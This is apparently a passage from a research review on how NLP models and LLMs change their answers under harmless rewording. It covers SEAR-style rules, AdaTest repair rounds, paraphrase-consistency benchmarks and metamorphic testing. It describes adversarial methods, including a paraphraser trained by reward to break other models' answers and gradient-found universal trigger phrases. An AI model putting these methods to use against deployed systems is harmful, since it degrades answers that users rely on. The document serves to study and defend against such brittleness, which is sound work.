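In 2018, Ribeiro and colleagues kept the original training data alongside the rule-generated copies, and a later experiment supports that choice. When Luz de Araujo and Roth finished training a reading model with the tests alone, its exact-match accuracy on ordinary SQuAD questions fell from 84.58% to 3.82%. Mixing in ordinary examples prevented this drop.

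Large language models may generalize more readily from one wording to another. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) describes fine-tuning models, using a single prompt template, to produce outputs that follow a probability distribution specified in the prompt. The improvement persisted when the researchers wrote the parameters in another format or put an irrelevant sentence about the weather in front. These changes were small, and the training taught a new skill rather than fixing a failure, but the models had learned more than the training wording. Training models to handle paraphrases also makes them more consistent, according to *RoParQ* (2025). However, in *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) still found rewordings that switched recent models between right and wrong answers, for more than 23% of questions in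 the worst case.

### Repairs that cause new faults

A repair can also break something that used to work, and a test set built from the rules used for the repair won't reveal it. Ribeiro and Lundberg studied this with AdaTest, a tool in which a language model suggests tests and a person picks the valid ones. Its second stage trains the model under test on the failures and then searches for new ones, repeating until failures become hard to find.

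In one example, a sentiment model labeled neutral statements about immigrants, such as "I am an undocumented new hire", as negative. After training on corrected examples, it learned to associate the topic with neutrality and often labeled any statement about immigration neutral, including "I oppose the Muslim ban". A second round of tests exposed this shortcut, and training on those tests removed it.

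In a controlled comparison, Ribeiro and Lundberg chose six topics each for sentiment analysis and duplicate-question detection on which RoBERTa models often failed. They repaired each topic either with 50 examples from a CheckList template or with AdaTest, which took about three or four rounds and produced an average of 42 to 56 tests per topic. They then tested the models on the whole CheckList suite, counting a topic as broken if its failure rate rose above 20%.

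AdaTest's repairs usually fixed the chosen topics and some others without breaking any. Training on the template examples often broke other topics, as did training on only the first round of AdaTest's examples. This suggests that repeating the rounds mattered, not just the variety of the sentences.

The damage also appeared on outside data. On PAWS, a difficult set of sentence pairs that may or may not be paraphrases, the original duplicate-question model scored 44.4%. Training on template examples for all six topics lowered this to 32.9%, while AdaTest raised it to 53.8%. On ordinary validation data, the two repaired models scored 91.0% and 91.1%, down from 91.9%. Checking for side effects with validation accuracy alone, as Ribeiro and colleagues did in 2018, would therefore not have distinguished the harmful repair from the helpful one.

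The 2018 retraining was a single round of this kind, using copies of training sentences edited by fixed rules. Each edit appears across the whole range of real training sentences, so the copies are more varied than 50 sentences from a template, and the model is less likely to learn a shortcut such as "immigration means neutral". It could still learn subtler shortcuts, such as ignoring tense after training on copies that change "is" to "was".

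In one of Ribeiro and Lundberg's case studies, a software team was building a model to spot tasks in emails and meeting notes. The team had already used CheckList to find bugs and GPT-3 to write extra training data. One member then spent about three hours repeatedly repairing the model with AdaTest. After the model was taught that "the experiment will be run next week" is a task, it also labeled "the event will be attended by the dean" as a task, and the next round corrected that. On two new datasets, the model's F1 score rose from about 66 with the earlier GPT-3 data to about 77. The team concluded that its earlier repairs had almost certainly taught the model similar shortcuts, which it had missed because it hadn't looked for new bugs after those repairs.

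## Do the findings hold for later models?

Later models still change their answers when someone rewords a question, although the strongest do so much less often than small ones. It is less clear whether a short list of search-and-replace rules would still capture many of these failures. A brief search found no rerun of the 2018 procedure on BERT or any later model.

### One paraphrase or five

Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-R1*, trained a 3-billion-parameter language model to reword factual questions so that another model answers them wrongly. A rewording got no reward if the language model DeepSeek-V3 judged that it had changed the meaning. Otherwise, it got more reward for differing from other rewordings of the same question. In the second stage of training, a rewording also had to produce a wrong answer to get any reward.

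They then tested eight models on rewordings of questions that each had answered correctly. They counted a failure only if DeepSeek-V3 judged the rewording equivalent to the original. The table gives some of the results for SimpleQuestions, a set of 9,910 short questions about single facts.

| Model | Correct in the original wording | Broken by one rewording | Broken by at least one of five |
|---|---|---|---|
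| Qwen2.5-3B | 2,106 | 40.1% | 86.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2,584 | 34.6% | 71.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4,258 | 38.1% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5 | 5,437 | 9.9% | 26.0% |

If five rewordings each had an independent 40.1% chance of breaking an answer, at least one would succeed about 92% of the time. Qwen2.5-3B's actual figure is close to that, so nearly all of its correct answers seem breakable with a few attempts. The same calculation for GPT-5 gives 41%, well above the actual 26%. GPT-5's failures are therefore concentrated in a smaller group of questions, and about three-quarters of its correct answers survived all five rewordings.

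The instructions to the paraphraser suggested double negatives, nested clauses and archaic language, which are less ordinary than the 2018 rules' edits, such as "What's" for "What is". The paraphraser's special training was also not essential on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. When Yu and colleagues gave the same instructions to DeepSeek-V3 without any further training, one of its rewordings broke 50.8% of Qwen2.5-7B's correct answers, compared with 45.5% for the trained paraphraser.

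The judge is a weak point, as the translation scorer was in 2018. DeepSeek-V3 accepted 87% of the trained model's rewordings on TruthfulQA, while human checkers accepted 83% of a sample from 100 questions. The difference could be sampling error, but GPT-5's failure rate on that dataset is only 6.2% for a single rewording, so a few misjudged questions could account for much of that rate.

### Stable averages, unstable answers

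Like Ribeiro and colleagues in 2018, Yu and colleagues started from correct answers, so they counted only those that became wrong. Faghih and colleagues also counted wrong answers that became correct. They wrote several paraphrases of each question with GPT-4.1-mini, filtered them with two automatic checks of meaning, and gave them to 13 models, the strongest of which was GPT-4.1.

On SimpleQA, another set of short factual questions, GPT-4.1 scored 38.3% with the original wording and an average of 37.4% across all the wordings. But on 29.7% of the questions, the verdict on its answer (correct, incorrect or not attempted) changed with the wording. On grade-school maths problems, the figure was 15.1%. Accuracy hardly moved because gains and losses nearly cancelled. The same effect makes a 2018 flip rate larger than the loss of accuracy.

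Among six versions of the model Qwen 3, ranging from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, the larger ones were more consistent, and so were versions that wrote out long reasoning before answering. Neither greater size nor reasoning eliminated the inconsistency.

*RoParQ* tests models on multiple-choice questions without giving them a passage to consult. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each paraphrased every question, which gave three wordings including the original. Llama-3.1-8B then answered each wording eight times, with the answer choices in a different order each time. A question entered the benchmark only if Llama got all eight right for exactly one or two of the three wordings.

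About a third of the candidate questions (10,274 of 31,610) met this condition. This is only a rough estimate of how often rewording matters, even for Llama-3.1-8B, because a model that gets eight out of eight on one wording and seven on another counts as inconsistent, and the single mistake may be due more to the order of the choices than to the wording. The benchmark also can't be used to estimate how common the problem is in other models, since it contains only questions on which one model was inconsistent.

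To score consistency, *RoParQ* takes a model's accuracy on each of the three wordings of a question and calculates their standard deviation, a measure of how far apart they are. It averages this over the n questions and converts the average to a logarithmic scale:

$$\mathrm{XParaCon} = -\log_2\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{STD}_i\right)$$

Higher scores mean more consistent answers, and each increase of 1 halves the average deviation. On general knowledge, Llama-3.1-8B scored 2.186, an average deviation of 22 percentage points. Llama-3.1-405B scored 3.272, or about 10 percentage points, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 3.428, or about 9.

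The measure gives high scores to models that are consistently wrong. On maths questions, Mistral-7B got 34.4% right and scored 2.728 for consistency, while Llama-3.1-8B got 73.8% right and scored 1.924. Consistency scores should therefore be reported alongside accuracy. Llama's score is also low partly because the questions were chosen for its inconsistent answers.

### Can training on paraphrases make a model consistent?

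The 2018 study tested its retrained models only on the rules used to retrain them. Yu and colleagues ran a broader test. They trained Qwen3-8B on their paraphraser's rewordings of SimpleQuestions, paired with the correct answers, and evaluated it on rewordings by four different models. They counted a question as correct only if Qwen3-8B answered every equivalent rewording correctly.

On SimpleQuestions, this strict score rose from 6.1% to 16.9% with rewordings from the paraphraser that had supplied the training data, and from 5.7% to 18.3% with rewordings from DeepSeek-V3. The improvement was therefore not limited to rewordings from the training paraphraser. On PopQA, a factual dataset not used in training, the score rose from 6.1% to 10.6% with DeepSeek-V3's rewordings.

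The share of questions that the model got right in at least one wording also fell, from 42.0% to 36.0% with DeepSeek-V3's rewordings of SimpleQuestions. Part of the gain in consistency thus came with a loss of occasional correct answers, though average accuracy over all rewordings still rose. It is unclear how much the rewordings contributed, as opposed to extra practice with factual questions. Training a second model on the same questions in their original wording would have helped to separate the two.

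*RoParQ* used a different kind of training. Its examples told the model to restate the question, write a paraphrase, and check that the paraphrase led to the same choice. On general knowledge, both accuracy and consistency improved for all three small models tested, and Llama-3.1-8B's average deviation fell from 22 to 16 points. On maths, the results were mixed:

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Consistency before | Consistency after |
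|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.8% | 68.5% | 1.924 | 2.316 |
| Mistral-7B | 34.4% | 40.5% | 2.728 | 2.617 |
| Qwen3-4B | 94.2% | 95.1% | 4.489 | 4.856 |

Llama became more consistent but less accurate, which most users would not consider a fix. In 2018, accuracy on ordinary questions barely changed. The edits were much smaller then, so the model had less to learn.

### How sensitive are the strongest models?

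*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent comparison. It tests eight models on six multiple-choice benchmarks after harmless edits to the prompts. Some edits changed the surface form of words, for example with typos or extra spaces. Others padded the prompt with characters such as quotation marks or blank lines, and others were paraphrases written by GPT-4o. The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points from the most damaging edit of each kind, averaged over the benchmarks.

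| Model | Word-level edits | Padding | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.49 | 1.87 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.32 | 0.77 | 5.66 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.54 | 5.41 | 0.49 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.42 | 21.61 | 0.00 |

Paraphrases did little damage to most of the models, while typos and similar edits hurt all of them. In 2018, Ribeiro and colleagues set aside character-level attacks because the corrupted text was unnatural. But people do make typos, and models now seem more vulnerable to such edits than to paraphrases, at least on these benchmarks.

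The paraphrase column probably makes the models look more stable than they are. The loss of 0.38 points is an average, and Faghih and colleagues show that many individual answers can change even when the average changes little. Romanou and colleagues also suggest that a language model's paraphrase may be easier to understand than the original because it uses more standard language. GPT-5's larger loss may be partly due to running with minimal internal reasoning.

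Romanou and colleagues also estimated how much of the variation in a model's results comes from the wording. Let pᵢ be the share of the different versions of question i that a model answers correctly. The variance of all its right and wrong answers then splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \mathrm{Var}(p_i) + \mathrm{mean}\left[p_i(1-p_i)\right]$$

The term Var(pᵢ) is large when some questions are easy for the model and others are hard. The other term is zero if editing a question never changes the model's verdict, and it grows as more answers change. For example, if a model always gets eight of ten questions right, always gets one wrong, and gets the last one right in half of its versions, the two terms are 0.1025 and 0.025, so the edits account for about 20% of the variation.

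In the experiment, the edits accounted for roughly half of the variation in most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter in the two commercial ones. The edits included typos and padding as well as paraphrases. These shares are upper limits, because each model ran only once on each version and some of its answers might have changed even without an edit.

None of these tests covers the strongest models of late 2026, and a brief search found no study that counts how many of their answers change when questions are reworded. The closest results found are in *Intelligent Multimodal Retrieval and Reasoning for Geospatial Knowledge Discovery* (2026), which reports scores of 77 for GPT-5.5 and 74 for Claude Opus 4.7 on reworded questions about geographic data. Scores on reworded questions alone don't show how many answers changed, and Claude Opus 4.7 may have had an advantage because it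 wrote the rewordings.

*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) tests which of several problems a model would deal with first. Rewording 262 prompts produced no statistically reliable shift in any of four recent models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro. But the test was not very sensitive. One of DeepSeek's rates fell from 36.6% to 30.9%, with a margin of error that ran from a fall of 12 points to a rise of one. These were also average rates for decisions with no single correct answer, so they are weak evidence about question answering.

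### Would short rules still describe the failures?

Yu and colleagues compared the rewordings that broke Qwen2.5-3B's answers with those that didn't, measuring word count and the depth of each sentence's grammatical tree, which grows as clauses nest inside one another. On average, the harmful rewordings were slightly longer and somewhat more complex, but the two groups overlapped so heavily that neither measure was much use for telling them apart.

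The failures could still follow simple rules despite this result. It rules out the theory that long or complicated questions cause the failures, but it doesn't test whether particular words do. A rule made of words and tags doesn't describe length or depth. Changing "color" to "colour" leaves both the same, and so does doubling a question mark. Two groups of questions could therefore look identical on these measures even if every harmful rewording contained the word "colour".

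A rule can also be useful when most of the edits it makes are harmless. By the rough estimate from the 2018 figures, color → colour broke only about 18% of the answers to colour questions, but it was worth finding because it applied to so many questions. Finding out whether such rules exist for a later model would require counting how often each small edit breaks an answer across a large set of questions, as the 2018 program did.

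GPT-5's results are one reason to expect less from rules. If its failures are concentrated in fragile questions, which fact a question asks about may matter more than its wording. Applying a rule could still expose those questions, but the rule would poorly describe why the model failed. This is only an inference from two failure rates, which were measured with much heavier rewordings than the 2018 edits.

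The paraphrases in recent studies are a poor source of short rules. The 2018 program builds a rule from the shortest unbroken run of words that differs between two sentences. When a paraphraser restructures a whole question, that run covers nearly all of it, so the resulting rule would match almost no other question.

Faghih and colleagues deliberately removed small edits. They kept a paraphrase only if the words it shared with the original made up less than 80% of the shorter text. "What colour is the tray?" shares four of its five words, or 80%, with "What color is the tray?", so their filter would discard it. The filter would also discard a question whose only change is a doubled question mark, since all the words stay the same. Their results therefore leave out most of the edits that the 2018 rules make, which recent models could handle better or worse than full paraphrases.

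### Tests with fixed edits

Software testers still use the idea of fixed edits in metamorphic testing. A tester doesn't need to know the correct output for any input, only how the outputs for two related inputs should compare. The 2018 definition of an adversary works the same way.

Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, collected 191 such relations from 44 papers. Several closely resemble the 2018 rules. In their catalogue, repeating the question mark should leave the answer unchanged in question answering, and contractions and changes of tense should leave the label unchanged in sentiment analysis. A change of tense in question answering, however, should change the answer, which matches the earlier objection to is → was.

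The researchers tried 36 of the relations on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2 in about 560,000 tests, and the models failed 18% of them on average. When the researchers checked 937 failures by hand, about 60% were real faults. According to *LLMORPH* (2026), which describes the testing tool, the share of false alarms ranged from 0% to 70%, depending on the edit and the task. As with the 2018 rules, a person still has to review what the program finds.

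The 18% is an average over many kinds of edit, and some of them, such as scrambling characters, are much harsher than a contraction. It doesn't measure how well later models handle the particular edits Ribeiro and colleagues found.

*perturber* (2026), a tool that makes small edits to text, comes with a dozen examples in which an edit a user could make by accident changes a model's answer to a school science question from right to wrong. The examples are illustrations and don't give a failure rate. But the failures came from visibly different kinds of edit, which supports testing with a varied collection of edits. The 2018 selection step had a similar purpose, since it favours rules that cause errors on different sentences.

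### Why has nobody rerun the method?

The installation instructions for *sears* call for TensorFlow 1.3.0, spaCy 1.9.0 and a build of PyTorch 0.2.0 that works only with Python 3.5, so installation fails at the PyTorch step on newer versions of Python. To test later models, it would probably be easier to rewrite the program than to restore its old environment, because the rule-making and selection steps are fairly short.

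*BERT-ATTACK* (2020) also attacks models by editing text, but it replaces words one at a time with substitutes that BERT predicts for that position in the sentence. The paper criticizes earlier hand-made rules for choosing substitutes because they ignore the surrounding words. Searching for edits sentence by sentence is better for breaking as many predictions as possible, but it produces a separate edit for every sentence. The 2018 rules were meant to spare developers from reading that many examples.

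The method most similar to the 2018 one seems to be that of *Model Robustness with Text Classification* (2020). It searches for replacements that apply to a pattern of words and part-of-speech tags, such as an adjective before a noun, and that change a classifier's decision. In one example, "additional" before "sound" can become "many", "extra", "full" or "total". The candidates are all words to which BERT gives a probability above 0.001.

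That test is weaker than the 2018 semantic score. BERT predicts which words fit in the gap, and words with opposite meanings often fit equally well. "Full sound" also means something different from "additional sound". The method uses the same pattern format as the 2018 rules, but it isn't a rerun, because it uses neither round-trip translation nor the 2018 score.

A proper rerun on a current model would need more than a new translation scorer and a new threshold. A chatbot answers in free text, so "1,230 km" and "about 1,230 kilometres" would count as different predictions unless the program recognised them as the same answer. Many chatbots also give varying answers to identical input, so the program would have to ask each question several times in its original wording, measure how often the answer changes, and subtract that from the flip rate.

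### What later work kept

CheckList, which Ribeiro and colleagues published two years after the rules, kept the requirement that a harmless edit should not change the prediction but dropped the automatic search for edits. People choose what to test and write the edits or sentence templates themselves. CheckList's list of abilities to test partly replaces the mining used in 2018. AdaTest later brought back automatic suggestions, this time from a language model.

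Like a semantically equivalent adversarial rule, a universal trigger is a single edit that works on many inputs, but it doesn't preserve meaning. Wallace and colleagues introduced these short phrases in 2019. Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, repeated the experiment on film reviews. Their program starts with a three-word phrase and uses the model's gradient to swap in words that cause more errors. Putting "sucks lifeless lifeless" in front of positive reviews reduced a classifier's accuracy on them from 91.0% to 8.6%.

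An insult in front of a favourable review changes what the text says, so the classifier isn't clearly wrong to change its label. Arockiaraj and colleagues looked for triggers that read more naturally and found phrases such as "irredeemably disgusting garbage", which are even weaker evidence of a fault because a reader would also take them as criticism. Wallace and colleagues found that "zoning tapping fiennes" could turn a positive prediction negative, which is better evidence because the phrase expresses no opinion. A 2018 rule could never produce this trigger, because the semantic filter would reject the result. Triggers can therefore reveal associations that no paraphrase would expose, but hardly any user would write such inputs.

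Researchers who study how to explain models have also adopted the rules. In *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021) classify a single adversary as a local explanation, which concerns one prediction, and a rule as a global explanation, which concerns the whole model. They also place rules among the most abstract forms of explanation, which tend to be easier to understand but may reflect the model's behaviour less faithfully.

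The 2018 results show that trade-off. The rule ? → ?? is very easy to understand, but it changes only about 3% of the reading model's correct answers. Someone who used the rule to predict a failure every time would be wrong about 97% of the time. Madsen and colleagues say one way to evaluate an explanation is to check whether it is useful to people. The 2018 experts judged whether the rules preserved meaning, but they were not asked to predict the model's behavior.
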